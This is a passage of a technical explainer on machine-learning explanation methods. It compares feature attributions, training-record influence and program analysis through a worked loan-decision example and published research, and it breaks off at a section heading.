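# Explaining a Model by Its Training Records or Its Source Code, Compared with Explaining It by Input Features

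## What are the three kinds of explanation?

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Lenders, hospitals and courts use such models in decisions about people, and many of the models are too complex for anyone to see the reasons for a particular decision. In this field, an explanation is extra information that accounts for the model's output. Most explanations score the features of the input, which are the facts about the case given to the model. Researchers have also developed two less common kinds, one that traces a decision to the records the model learnt from and one that analyses the program that computes it.

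### Models and training

A model turns features into an output by means of parameters, numbers stored inside it. In a linear model, for example, each feature has one parameter, its weight, and the output is the weighted sum of the features. Training is the process that sets the parameters. It needs a training set, made up of training records, each of which holds the features of one past case and the right answer for it, or label. It also needs a loss function, which measures how far the model's output for a record lies from the label. The squared difference is a simple choice. Training then looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss over all n records as small as possible:

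average loss = (1/n) × [L(z₁, θ) + L(z₂, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)]

Here L is the loss function and z₁ to zₙ are the records.

For many models the search follows a gradient, a list of slopes measuring how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. Training moves each parameter slightly against its slope, recomputes the slopes, and repeats. Shokri, Strobel and Zick work through a small example in *Privacy Risks of Explaining Machine Learning Models*, a June 2019 preprint. The example has two training records, x = 1 with label 1 and x = −1 with label 0. The model has a single parameter θ and returns 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), a number between 0 and 1. θ starts at 0, where the output is 0.5 for both records and the slope of the loss is −0.25. One training step raises θ to 0.25 and the output for x = 1 to 0.56. That output reaches 0.87 after ten steps and 0.999 after a thousand.

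Gradients can also be taken with respect to the features. The parameters then stay fixed, and the gradient measures how the output would change if the input changed slightly. Both kinds of gradient appear in explanation methods, and it matters which one a method uses.

Some models, such as decision trees, need no gradient. A decision tree puts each case through yes-or-no tests until it reaches an end point, or leaf. The leaf's answer is usually the most common label among the training records that reached it.

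### A loan program

An invented lender serves as an example for comparing the three kinds of explanation. Its program receives three features, each 0 or 1. I is 1 if the applicant's income is high, and A and B are two facts about the applicant's address. The features are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the eight possible combinations are equally common. The program approves a loan if I = 1 and A = B, which is true for two of the eight combinations.

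Each applicant also has a protected trait Z, such as ethnicity, which the program never receives. Z is 1 exactly when A and B differ. Neither address fact alone carries any information about Z. Half of applicants with A = 1 have Z = 1, as do half of those with A = 0. Together, however, the two facts determine Z. The program therefore refuses everyone with Z = 1 and approves half of those with Z = 0.

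The applicant whose case needs explaining has I = 1, A = 1 and B = 0. The program that refuses her is a decision tree that the lender trained on past cases. It tests I, then A, then B, and the applicant's leaf holds five training records, four refusals and one approval. Because the leaf fixes all three features, these records have the same feature values as the applicant and differ only in their labels.

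### Three things to change

In *High Dimensional Model Explanations*, Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020) divide earlier work into explanations based on training records, source code and input features, and they place most of the literature in the third group. They cite *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) as an example of record-based work and *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) as an example of work on source code.

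Patel, Strobel and Zick do not argue for this division, and its categories are not quite parallel. "Record-based" describes what an explanation returns, while "source code" describes what the method has to read. In the formal definitions of the 2019 preprint by Shokri and colleagues, a record-based explanation is a subset of the training set and a feature-based explanation is a vector with one number per feature. The preprint defines no corresponding output for source code. It lists source code as extra information that a method may assume, alongside the ability to query the model, prior knowledge of the data and knowledge of the type of model. *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* (Patel, Shokri and Zick, 2020) gives the same list.

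The three kinds line up better if one sorts them by what the method changes in order to see what follows.

A feature-based explanation comes from changing the input while keeping the model fixed. If the applicant had B = 1 instead of B = 0, her address facts would match and the program would approve her. If only her income changed, to low, the program would still refuse her. Feature-based methods combine many such comparisons into a score for each feature.

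A record-based explanation changes the training set and keeps the applicant the same. Koh and Liang observed that earlier work had explained predictions in terms of a fixed model, and they asked, "how can we explain where the model came from?" They consider how a prediction would differ if one training record had been missing. Finding this exactly would require retraining the model for each record, so they estimate it with influence functions. In the loan example, retraining is easy. If we delete one of the four refusals in the applicant's leaf and learn the tree again, and the tree keeps its shape, the leaf has three refusals and one approval, so the answer is still a refusal.

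A source-based explanation comes from changing an intermediate result while the program runs. Datta and colleagues split a program into one computation and everything that uses its result. They replace that result with the one computed for another person chosen at random, and check whether the output changes. In the loan tree, the tests on A and B that follow I = 1 together check whether A equals B. Changing the result of that check from "no" to "yes" makes the program approve the applicant, although her A and B are still 1 and 0. Datta and colleagues look for intermediate results that both affect the output in this way and closely track a protected trait, a combination they call proxy use.

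Datta and colleagues' method fits the scheme less neatly than the other two in one respect. Feature-based and record-based explanations start from a single query, the input whose prediction someone wants explained. Datta and colleagues average the effect of an intermediate result over the population, so their explanation describes the program rather than one prediction. A refused applicant can learn about her own case only by following her inputs through the part of the program that the analysis identifies.

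The answers from the three changes can vary independently. Suppose a second lender had 400 refusals and 100 approvals in the same leaf and ended up with the same tree. Every feature score and every result of analysing the program would be the same as at the first lender, but a single refusal would count for far less. Or suppose a third lender looked up each decision in a table of the eight combinations. Its decisions would match the first lender's exactly, but its program would have no separate step that compares A with B.

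### What access each kind needs

Lučić (2022), in *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models*, separates model-specific methods, which need access to the model's inner workings, from model-agnostic ones, which treat it as a black box. Only feature-based explanations are readily available in model-agnostic form, and even these need some data. Patel, Shokri and Zick point out that the data should come from the same distribution as the training set, because otherwise the explanation may describe behaviour on inputs the model would never receive.

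| Kind | What changes | Access to the model | Access to data | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based | The input | Running it on altered inputs; for some methods, gradients | A baseline input or a sample of realistic cases | A score for each feature |
| Record-based | The training set | The training procedure, or the parameters and the gradients of the loss | The training records and their labels | The training records with the most effect |
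| Source-based | An intermediate result | The text of the program | A sample of the population, with the protected trait if the search is for proxies | A part of the program |

An outsider who can only submit applications and read the replies is therefore limited, in practice, to the top row. Using the other rows requires the lender's cooperation or a regulator with the power to compel it. Datta and colleagues state that they assume an audit by a trusted operator of the system, or by an oversight body that has the models and knows how the data are distributed. Lučić sees a contradiction in trying to understand a model while treating it as a black box, though she grants that auditors sometimes have no other choice.

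### Records, prototypes and invented cases

The name "record-based" is not standard. Koh and Liang wrote of "influence", but Shokri, Strobel and Zick explain in a footnote to their 2019 preprint that they found "influence measures" too generic. Their objection is reasonable, since they also use that phrase for feature scores. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, the revised version of the preprint, calls the same method "example-based", probably because surveys usually use that heading.

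*Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a scoping review, treats "example-based", "record-based", "instance-based" and "case-based" as names for one category, which includes influence functions, prototypes and counterfactuals. All three show the user a case, but they differ in where the case comes from and why the method picked it.

A counterfactual is a case close to the query that gets a different output, and many methods invent one. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020), another survey, gives an example from diabetes prediction, in which the patient would have a risk score of 0.51 if their two-hour serum insulin level were 154.3. The training set need not have included a patient with those values. Such an explanation looks like a record, but it comes from changing the input, so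 it belongs with feature-based work under the scheme above.

Prototypes are real records that typify a class or a dataset. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) note in *Natural Example-Based Explainability* that most methods select them without using the model. With these methods, a lender's typical refused applicant would be the same person whichever model it had trained, and deleting her record might change nothing about the model.

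A list of similar records is easier to mistake for a record-based explanation, because the records most like the query are often real training records and often affect the prediction. Koh and Liang tested the idea on a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. For one image of a 7, they found a training image, also labelled 7, that made the model less confident of the right answer. A search for similar records with the same label would have offered that image as support. Similarly, all five records in the applicant's leaf match her perfectly, but one is an approval and counts against the decision it would be listed to explain. From here on, a record-based explanation means one that lists training records and selects them by their effect on the prediction.

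### One family or three?

Other papers divide the field differently. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) also has three categories, but only feature attribution matches one of those above. Its example-based category includes any representative sample from the data. Its "function-based" category includes explanations that can themselves produce a prediction, such as a short list of if-then rules or a simple model that imitates a complex one near the query. Poché and colleagues add explanations by concepts (a tree by its trunk, branches and leaves) and explanations in ordinary language. A rule or sentence of this sort may be easier to read than a list of scores, but its content still has to come from examining the model.

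A more serious challenge to the division is that the three kinds may be fundamentally similar. In the position paper *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (also known as *Building Bridges, Not Walls*), Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that feature attribution, data attribution (their term for record-based explanation) and component attribution are one problem. Components are internal parts of a model, such as a neural network's artificial neurons or layers. Zhang, Han and colleagues say all three methods aim for a function that scores the elements responsible for a given output, and differ only in whether those elements are input features, training records or components.

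The paper's evidence is a grid of published methods. One technique is to delete something and observe how the output changes. For features, this is occlusion, such as placing grey squares over parts of an image. For records it is leave-one-out retraining, and for components it is causal tracing. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among players, has versions for all three, as does fitting a simple linear model to the results of many deletions. The paper presents gaps in the grid as research leads. For example, second derivatives are common in data attribution but missing from the paper's list of component methods.

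The grid is good evidence that the techniques overlap, but it is not a reason to treat the explanations as substitutes. Zhang and colleagues call the three kinds complementary. For example, they suggest that feature scores might show that a model doesn't rely on a sensitive feature, while studying its components reveals neurons that encode a biased pattern. They also report an opposing view, that the three research areas developed with different aims and have done well separately.

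Explanations that use the same mathematics can also differ greatly in how much computation they need. An exact Shapley calculation for the loan program's three features takes eight runs of the program, one for each combination of features. The same calculation for the five records in the applicant's leaf requires training a new tree on each of 32 versions of the training set, and each additional record doubles that number.

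Component attribution is the method most similar to source-based explanation, since both change an intermediate value in the computation. However, a component's score measures only how much the component affects the output. Datta and colleagues also require a strong association with the protected trait, which experiments on the program can't establish without data about who has the trait. The parts are also harder to interpret in component attribution, because neurons aren't labeled, while someone reading the loan program can understand what the comparison of A with B means.

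## What does a feature-based explanation tell you?

A feature-based explanation of the refused applicant's case consists of three numbers, one each for I, A and B. A positive number usually means that the feature's value raised the output, and a negative number that it lowered the output. The numbers depend on what the method compares her with, so different methods can give quite different numbers for the same applicant and program.

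### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

The simplest score is the gradient with respect to the features. For feature j of the query x, with f as the model's output, it is a slope:

gradient score of j = ∂f/∂xⱼ, measured at x

A decision tree has no useful slopes, because its output stays flat and then jumps. A formula that gives the same eight answers as the loan program does have them:

f = I × (1 − A − B + 2AB)

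At the applicant's values, the slopes are 0 for I, −1 for A and +1 for B. These slopes are right as advice, since lowering A to 0 or raising B to 1 would get her the loan. But they also depend on how the formula behaves for inputs between 0 and 1, which no applicant has. The formula I × (1 − (A − B)²) gives the same eight answers, but its slopes are 0, −2 and +2.

The gradient can also be close to zero for a feature that matters. The one-parameter model in the training example returned 0.999 for x = 1 after a thousand steps. The slope of its output at that point is below 0.01, although x is the model's only input.

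Integrated Gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017, deals with this by comparing the query with a second input, the baseline x′:

score of j = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × the average slope ∂f/∂xⱼ along the straight line from x′ to x

The small model returns 0.5 at x′ = 0. Measured from there, the score of x is 0.499, which is the whole rise in the output. The scores from this method always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

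### LIME and Quantitative Input Influence

LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), needs no slopes. It makes altered copies z of the query, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model g to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the query. It looks for the weights w that minimise

the sum over all copies of closeness(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ

usually with a penalty that keeps the linear model simple. The weights w₁ to wₙ are the scores. In the loan example, let zⱼ be 1 if a copy keeps the applicant's value for feature j and 0 if not, and leave out the penalty. If all eight possible copies count equally, both address facts score zero. If a copy's weight halves with each changed feature, both facts get negative scores. The program is the same in both cases, and only the definition of "close" has changed.

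Datta, Sen and Zick proposed an early causal method, Quantitative Input Influence, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (2016). It replaces a feature's value with one drawn at random, independently of the other features, and measures the average change in the output. The applicant is refused whatever her income, so I scores 0. A random value for A gets her approved half the time, so A scores 0 − 1/2 = −1/2, and so does B. Random values for both also get her approved half the time, so their joint effect is −1/2, not the −1 you get by adding their separate scores. Someone therefore has to decide how to divide the joint effect between A and B.

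### Shapley values for the refused applicant

Datta, Sen and Zick turned to the Shapley value for that division, as did Lundberg and Lee (2017) in SHAP, now a widely used method. Let v(S) be the average output when the features in the set S keep the applicant's values and the others vary as they do in the population. With n features, the score of j is

φⱼ = the sum, over every set S without j, of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with j) − v(S)]

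The factor in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. For the loan program the values are:

- v(no features) = 1/4, the approval rate in the whole population
- v(I) = 1/2
- v(A) = v(B) = 1/4
- v(I, A) = v(I, B) = 1/2
- v(A, B) = v(I, A, B) = 0

There are six orders in which to add the three features. Adding A before B doesn't change the average approval rate, because A alone gives no information about whether the address facts match. Adding A after B lowers the rate by 1/4 if income hasn't been added yet (one order) and by 1/2 if it has (two orders). A's score is its average effect over the six orders, −5/24, and B gets the same score by symmetry. Adding income raises the rate by 1/4 in the four orders where at least one address fact is still missing and doesn't change it in the other two, so income scores +1/6. The three scores add up to −1/4, which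 is the applicant's output of 0 minus the initial average approval rate of 1/4.

These scores explain why she did worse than the average applicant. Someone might instead ask why she did worse than the people who got loans, all of whom have high income. Half of them have A = B = 1, and she differs from that half only in B, so B gets the whole score of −1. The other half have A = B = 0, so A gets the whole score when she is compared with them. Each answer is correct for its comparison, so a lender that chooses the baseline has some choice over which feature gets the blame.

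| Method | Comparison | I | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Very small changes to her values | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Quantitative Input Influence, one feature at a time | A random value for that feature | 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| LIME without a penalty | All eight copies, equally weighted | +1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| LIME without a penalty | Weight halves with each changed feature | +4/9 | −2/9 | −2/9 |
| Shapley value | The average applicant | +1/6 | −5/24 | −5/24 |
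| Shapley value | The approved applicants | 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 |

Integrated Gradients gives exactly the Shapley values here, +1/6, −5/24 and −5/24, when applied to the first of the two formulas above with a baseline of 1/2 for every feature. Applying it to the other formula doubles each value, although both formulas give the same output for every real applicant.

### What single scores leave out

The scores don't show that A and B matter only in combination. An applicant who sees −5/24 beside each of her address facts might conclude that she should change both, but she would then have A = 0 and B = 1, and the program would refuse her again.

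Patel and colleagues propose scoring sets of features as well as single ones, using the Banzhaf interaction index from game theory. For a pair of features it takes every set T of the remaining features and averages

v(T with both) − v(T with the first only) − v(T with the second only) + v(T)

This is the part of the joint effect that the two separate effects don't account for. For A and B, T can be empty or contain income. The empty set gives 0 − 1/4 − 1/4 + 1/4 = −1/4, income gives 0 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/2 = −1/2, and the index is −3/8. The pairs that combine income with an address fact get only −1/8 each. (Patel and colleagues define v with one fixed baseline input, while this calculation keeps the average applicant.)

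Their argument for this index over its rivals is that it is the only one to satisfy four axioms:

- Symmetry: renumbering the features makes no difference.
- Generalised 2-efficiency: if two features merge into one, the merged feature's score is the sum of the two old ones. Whether software reads "isn't" as one word or as "is" and "n't" should not alter the total.
- The limit condition: the score for the set of all features is the part of their joint effect that no smaller set accounts for.
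- Monotonicity: if a set's joint effect is at least as large in one model as in another whatever the other features are, and larger in at least one case, its score must be larger too.

The case for the index is only as strong as these axioms. Shapley interaction scores fail the merging axiom, for example, but someone who wants the scores for single features to add up to the gap from the baseline may still prefer them. Banzhaf scores for single features don't always add up to that gap. In the loan example they are +3/16, −3/16 and −3/16, which add up to −3/16 instead of −1/4.

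Patel and colleagues try the index on a film review that calls a science-fiction film "not a bad movie". A neural network with 110 million parameters correctly classifies the review as positive. The index gives "not" and "bad" little importance separately but a strong positive score as a pair. The comparison with LIME is less clear because the paper describes LIME's scores inconsistently. In the introduction, LIME gives both words strongly negative scores, but in the experiment it gives "not" a strongly positive score and "bad" a score near zero.

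A second example is easier to check because the model is a small decision tree, which predicts whether someone earns over $50,000 a year. With one person's age and education filled in and the other features at their baseline values, the tree's output is 0.15. Adding her marital status raises it to 0.67. Adding her capital gains alone leaves it at 0.15, but adding both raises it to 1.00. Her capital gains therefore add either nothing or 0.33, depending on whether her marital status has already been added, and no single number can express both effects.

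Pair scores take more computation, and the number of pairs grows quickly, so 30 features have 435 pairs. You also couldn't tell from the −3/8 that A and B together determine the protected trait Z, because the calculation doesn't include Z.

### Inputs that nobody would submit

Most of these methods run the model on invented cases, some of which could not exist. *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification* (Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick, 2017) gives the example of a medical model that has to classify pregnant men. Nothing in training makes a model's outputs sensible for such cases, but those outputs still affect the scores for real patients.

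A dishonest developer can exploit this. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a model can discriminate against real people but behave harmlessly on the artificial inputs these methods generate, which makes its explanations look fair. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the attack. The problem is most serious for an outside auditor who relies on explanations to catch a lender that is hiding discrimination. A developer debugging her own model has no reason to deceive herself, though the explanations may still mislead her.

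The obvious fix is to use only realistic cases. One version of SHAP does this by averaging over people who share the features in S, so a known feature also affects the values the method uses for the rest. Sliwinski and colleagues go further with a measure that never queries the model and instead uses a dataset of past cases and their labels. Each past case with the applicant's outcome pulls her scores towards its feature values, and each case with the opposite outcome pushes them away. The strength of each effect depends on how far the case is from hers.

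Both solutions can credit a feature that the program never reads. Suppose the lender also recorded a feature C that always equalled I, and the program ignored it. Both would give C the same score as I. Quantitative Input Influence would correctly give C a score of zero, but only by using made-up applicants whose C and I differ. When features are closely linked, a method therefore has to either use impossible inputs or credit features that the program ignores. If the goal is to find out what the program depends on, impossible inputs are usually the lesser problem, provided nobody has tampered with the model.

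### Impossibility theorems

The scores can also fail at the tasks people use them for. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large group of methods can do no better than random guessing at two simple tasks. One is recourse, or working out whether someone should raise or lower a feature to get a better result. The other is finding out whether the output responds to a feature at all, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

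The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is linear if, for any model that is a sum of one function per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions.

The idea behind the proof is easiest to see with a single feature. Completeness then forces the score to equal f(x) minus the model's average output over the baseline, and that average depends on what the model does far from x. Suppose one model's output rises around x and another's falls. Adjusting each model far from x can give both the same score, so a user who sees only the score cannot tell them apart. In general, the worst-case probability of a right answer about the rising models and the worst-case probability of a right answer about the falling ones sum to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

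The proof assumes that the feature varies continuously around x and that part of the baseline lies outside the region the user is asking about. It also assumes that the possible models are varied enough to combine any behaviour near x with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second assumption, but linear models don't, and for them the scores are reliable. The proof also doesn't cover the loan program, because its three features are yes-or-no, although Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to discrete features with more than a few values.

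Results on tables of real data suggest that this problem is not confined to artificial, worst-case models. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of five tables and three sets of images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but every method was close to guessing on images, where the test was hard because each feature was a single pixel.

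Misreading these scores can have serious practical consequences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials whose authors concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the measured benefit to survival. That conclusion does not follow, because positive and negative effects can cancel out and leave a score near zero.

They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on cases that answer it. They calculate that, for a model with ten features whose output can't change faster than the features do, about 20,000 runs would detect, over 90% of the time, whether a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%. In the loan example, though, three runs are enough to show what would happen if the applicant changed one fact. Shapley values remain a reasonable way to divide the gap between her result and the average,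 but that is a different question from what she should change.

### Does the explanation depend on what the model learnt?

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested pictures that highlight the pixels with the highest scores by replacing a trained network's parameters with random numbers and computing the pictures again. A picture that hardly changes cannot show what the network learnt. Plain gradients passed, but some popular refinements of them failed, and their pictures looked convincing mainly because they traced the outlines of objects. Passing the test does not prove that a method is good, since a score may change with the parameters and still be wrong.

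*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, describes the opposite problem, in which scores change too readily. Its main theorem is that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on the fact that models can fit the same data equally well while depending on different features. If income and savings nearly always rise together, one training run may produce a model that relies on income and the next a model that relies on savings. This counts against reading scores as facts about lending in general, or expecting a lender's explanations to still hold after it next updates its model, but not against using scores to describe one particular model.

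### Tests on language models

For a language model, the features are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Gradient methods measure how much the model's output changes when the numbers that represent a token inside the model change slightly. Occlusion, which *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) includes in its comparison, masks a token and measures how much less likely the model's answer becomes.

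Researchers usually check such scores by removing the high-scoring tokens to see whether the output changes, or by keeping only those tokens to see whether it stays the same. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) identifies a flaw in a recent version of this check. That version keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, so a method with higher average scores keeps more of the text. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words and got 0.132 on the keeping test, while Integrated Gradients kept about 18 and got 0.089.

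Huang and Chan corrected the check so that every method keeps the same share of the words, and ran it on two models with seven and eight billion parameters. On the keeping test, Integrated Gradients now beat random scores on both models, and no method was clearly best. On the removal test, Integrated Gradients beat random scores on one model, by 0.864 to 0.779, but tied with them on the other. Huang and Chan's own new method did best on the removal test. Across methods, scores beat random ones only when more than half of the words were kept or removed. Huang and Chan are unsure why. The models may need a lot of context to do the task, or the methods may be ranking the wrong words highest.

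Results are better for a narrower question. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, asked why a model chose a particular wrong token over a particular right one. Their method takes the difference between the model's scores for the two tokens and distributes it back through the layers to the input. In one case, a small model wrote a comma after being told not to use any. The analysis showed that the word "commas" in the instruction had not counted against the comma in the small model, but had done so in a larger version.

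In tests of following instructions, using tools and writing code, the researchers could identify a likely cause from the input scores alone in most of the failures they analysed, but many failures in mathematics stayed unexplained. On average, masking about two high-scoring tokens was enough to turn the model away from its error, which is better evidence than the researchers' own reading of the scores. However, the method works only when replacing a single wrong token corrects the answer, and only 17% to 41% of failures qualified, depending on the test. None of the models had more than about eight billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the results apply to the largest systems.

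The direction of an effect seems harder to get right than its size. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies SHAP and Integrated Gradients to 116 features inside a language model instead of to its input words, and compares the scores with the effects of changing each feature directly. The size of the scores correlated modestly with the size of the effects (between 0.25 and 0.28), but their signs had no reliable relation to whether a feature pushed the output up or down. This agrees with Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem that a positive score does not imply that increasing the feature increases the output.

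Long answers are also hard to explain by input features. A model writes one token at a time and reads its earlier tokens, so a word in the prompt can affect the conclusion through the tokens in between. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, note that existing methods link each new token directly to the prompt and leave out these intermediate steps. They report that including the steps made the scores more faithful, with average gains of up to 40%.

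### Cost and access

Feature scores remain the most common kind of explanation partly because they take little computation. A gradient takes one backward pass through the model. Bilodeau and colleagues used 20 points along the line for Integrated Gradients and 100 altered copies for LIME. Shapley values take more computation because thirty features already have over a billion subsets, so in practice software estimates the values from a sample. For these estimates, Bilodeau and colleagues used 500 subsets and 100 training records. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that even sampling becomes slow on long texts.

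An outsider who can only run the model can use LIME, occlusion, Quantitative Input Influence and the general form of SHAP, but not gradient methods. None of these methods, including gradient methods, needs the labels the model learnt from. If the lender deleted its past cases and kept only its program and the approximate make-up of its applicants, it could still compute every score in the table above.

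## How is a prediction traced to training records?

Unlike feature scores, a record-based explanation requires the lender's past cases. The usual measure for ranking them is the leave-one-out effect, the change in the query's prediction or loss after removing one training record and retraining the model. Shokri and colleagues define the explanation as the k records with the largest effects, along with the size of each effect.

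### Leaving out one record

Statisticians developed the idea as a way to find records with too much weight in a regression. Koh and Liang trace it to work in the 1970s and 1980s, much of it by Cook, on datasets as small as 24 records.

A small example is enough to show the calculations. The model is y = θx, with one parameter, and the training records (x, y) are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6). With squared loss, the best θ is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x²:

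θ = (1 + 4 + 18) / (1 + 4 + 9) = 23/14 ≈ 1.643

The first two records lie on the line with θ = 1, and the third pulls the line up. Removing the third record gives θ = 1.000, removing the first gives 1.692, and removing the second gives 1.900.

Cook's distance combines these changes into one number per record. The textbook chapter *Influential Instances* defines it as the sum of the squared changes in the model's predictions for all the records, divided by the number of features times the mean squared error. The divisor is the same for every record, so the records can be ranked by the sums alone. The sums for the three records, in order, are 0.03, 0.93 and 5.79.

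A related quantity, leverage, measures how much the model's prediction for a record changes when that record's own label changes. Here it equals the record's x² divided by the sum of x² over all the records. This is 9/14 for the third record, so raising its label from 6 to 7 would raise the model's prediction for it by 9/14. Leverage depends only on the features. If the third record were (3, 3) instead, its leverage would still be 9/14, but deleting it would not change the model, because it lies on the line fitted to the other two.

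*Influential Instances* points out that if a model takes a day to train, retraining it without each of 1,000 records in turn takes almost three years. Training a neural network also usually starts from random parameters and takes the records in random order. Two runs on the same records can therefore produce different models, so part of the change after deleting a record may be chance. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) propose predicting how the whole distribution of outputs over training runs depends on the dataset, because a record can change the spread of the outputs without changing their average.

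### Deriving the influence function

An influence function avoids retraining by replacing the deletion with a very small change in the record's weight. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) traces the technique to Hampel's work in robust statistics in 1974. Koh and Liang give a standard derivation:

1. Let R(θ) be the average loss over all n records, and θ̂ the parameters that minimise it. Give record z a small extra weight ε. The new best parameters, θ̂(ε), minimise R(θ) + ε L(z, θ).
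2. All slopes are zero at a minimum, so ∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters.
3. Write Δ for the change θ̂(ε) − θ̂. For a small Δ, the gradient of R at the new parameters is roughly its old value plus HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R at θ̂. The old value is zero because θ̂ was a minimum. Ignoring terms that contain both ε and Δ leaves HΔ + ε ∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0.
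4. Solving for Δ gives Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).
5. Each record has a weight of 1/n in the average, so deleting z means setting ε to −1/n. The parameters then move by about (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).
6. Multiplying this movement by the gradient of the query's loss gives the effect on the query q:

change in q's loss after deleting z ≈ (1/n) ∇L(q, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The gradient of z measures how hard the record was pulling on the parameters, and it is large for records that the model fits badly. The inverse Hessian accounts for the resistance of the whole training set. If the average loss rises steeply when a parameter moves, then removing one record won't move that parameter far. The gradient of q converts the movement into a change in the query's loss. A positive result means that the record was helping, because the loss rises without it. (Koh and Liang's own formula has the opposite sign, since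 it describes adding weight.)

Calculating the query's loss requires the right answer, which a lender doesn't have for a new applicant. Replacing ∇L(q, θ̂) with the gradient of the model's output gives the estimated change in the prediction instead of the change in the loss.

The derivation assumes that the loss has second derivatives and that the average loss is strictly convex, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. It also assumes that training reached that point and that the deletion changes the parameters only slightly. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, have no gradients. Neural networks have gradients, but their loss isn't convex and training often stops before reaching a minimum. Koh and Liang handle this by fitting a bowl-shaped function to the loss around the trained parameters, adding a constant to the Hessian's diagonal if the loss curves downward in some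 directions. Mlodozeniec and colleagues later derived influence functions without assuming convexity, as a limiting case of differentiating through the steps of training.

### Checking the estimate on three records

For the line y = θx, the Hessian is 2 × 14/3 = 28/3. The third record has a gradient of −2 × 3 × (6 − 4.929) = −6.43. The estimated change in θ is therefore

(1/3) × (3/28) × (−6.43) ≈ −0.230

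which gives a new θ of 1.413. The true value is 1.000, so the estimate has the right direction but only 36% of the right size.

The error arises because the Hessian still includes the deleted third record, which supplied 9 of the 14 units in the sum of squares. Dividing the estimated change by 1 minus the record's leverage corrects this. Here −0.230 divided by 5/14 is −0.643, and θ becomes exactly 1.000. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) proves that an estimate using the Hessian of the remaining records has no error when the loss is quadratic, as it is here.

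The correction matters much less for ordinary records. The first record has a leverage of 1/14, and the uncorrected estimate for deleting it is 1.689, compared with a true value of 1.692. In linear regression the leverages add up to the number of parameters, so if there are thousands of records and few parameters, most leverages are tiny. The uncorrected formula is least accurate for unusual records, which an explanation would often list.

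For the query (4, 4), the model predicts 6.57, with a loss of 6.61 and a loss gradient of 20.6. Multiplying the gradient by −0.230 gives an estimated change in loss of −4.72. The true change is −6.61, because without the third record the model predicts exactly 4 and the loss falls to zero.

### Deleting records from the loan tree

The refused applicant's leaf contains four refusals and one approval, so its approval share is 0.20. If the tree's tests stay fixed, removing one refusal raises the share to 0.25 and removing the approval lowers it to 0, so no single deletion gets her the loan. If the lender retrained the whole tree after each deletion, records in other leaves could also affect her result by changing which feature the tree tests first.

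With the tests fixed, the share is an average, so the influence formula works even though the model is a tree. Each of the five records has a leverage of 1/5. The uncorrected estimates of the share are 0.24 after deleting a refusal and 0.04 after deleting the approval. Dividing each estimated change in the share by 4/5 gives the exact answers.

It takes several deletions to reverse the decision. Removing three refusals leaves a tie, and removing all four leaves only the approval. Adding four single effects of 0.05 to the original approval share of 0.20 gives 0.40, but the true share after removing all four refusals is 1. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) makes the general objection to leave-one-out effects that deleting one of several copies of a record may change nothing, even if the copies together were decisive. Influence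 estimates for groups are also sums of single effects. Koh and colleagues found that such sums usually rank groups well but understate their effects.

### Koh and Liang's experiments

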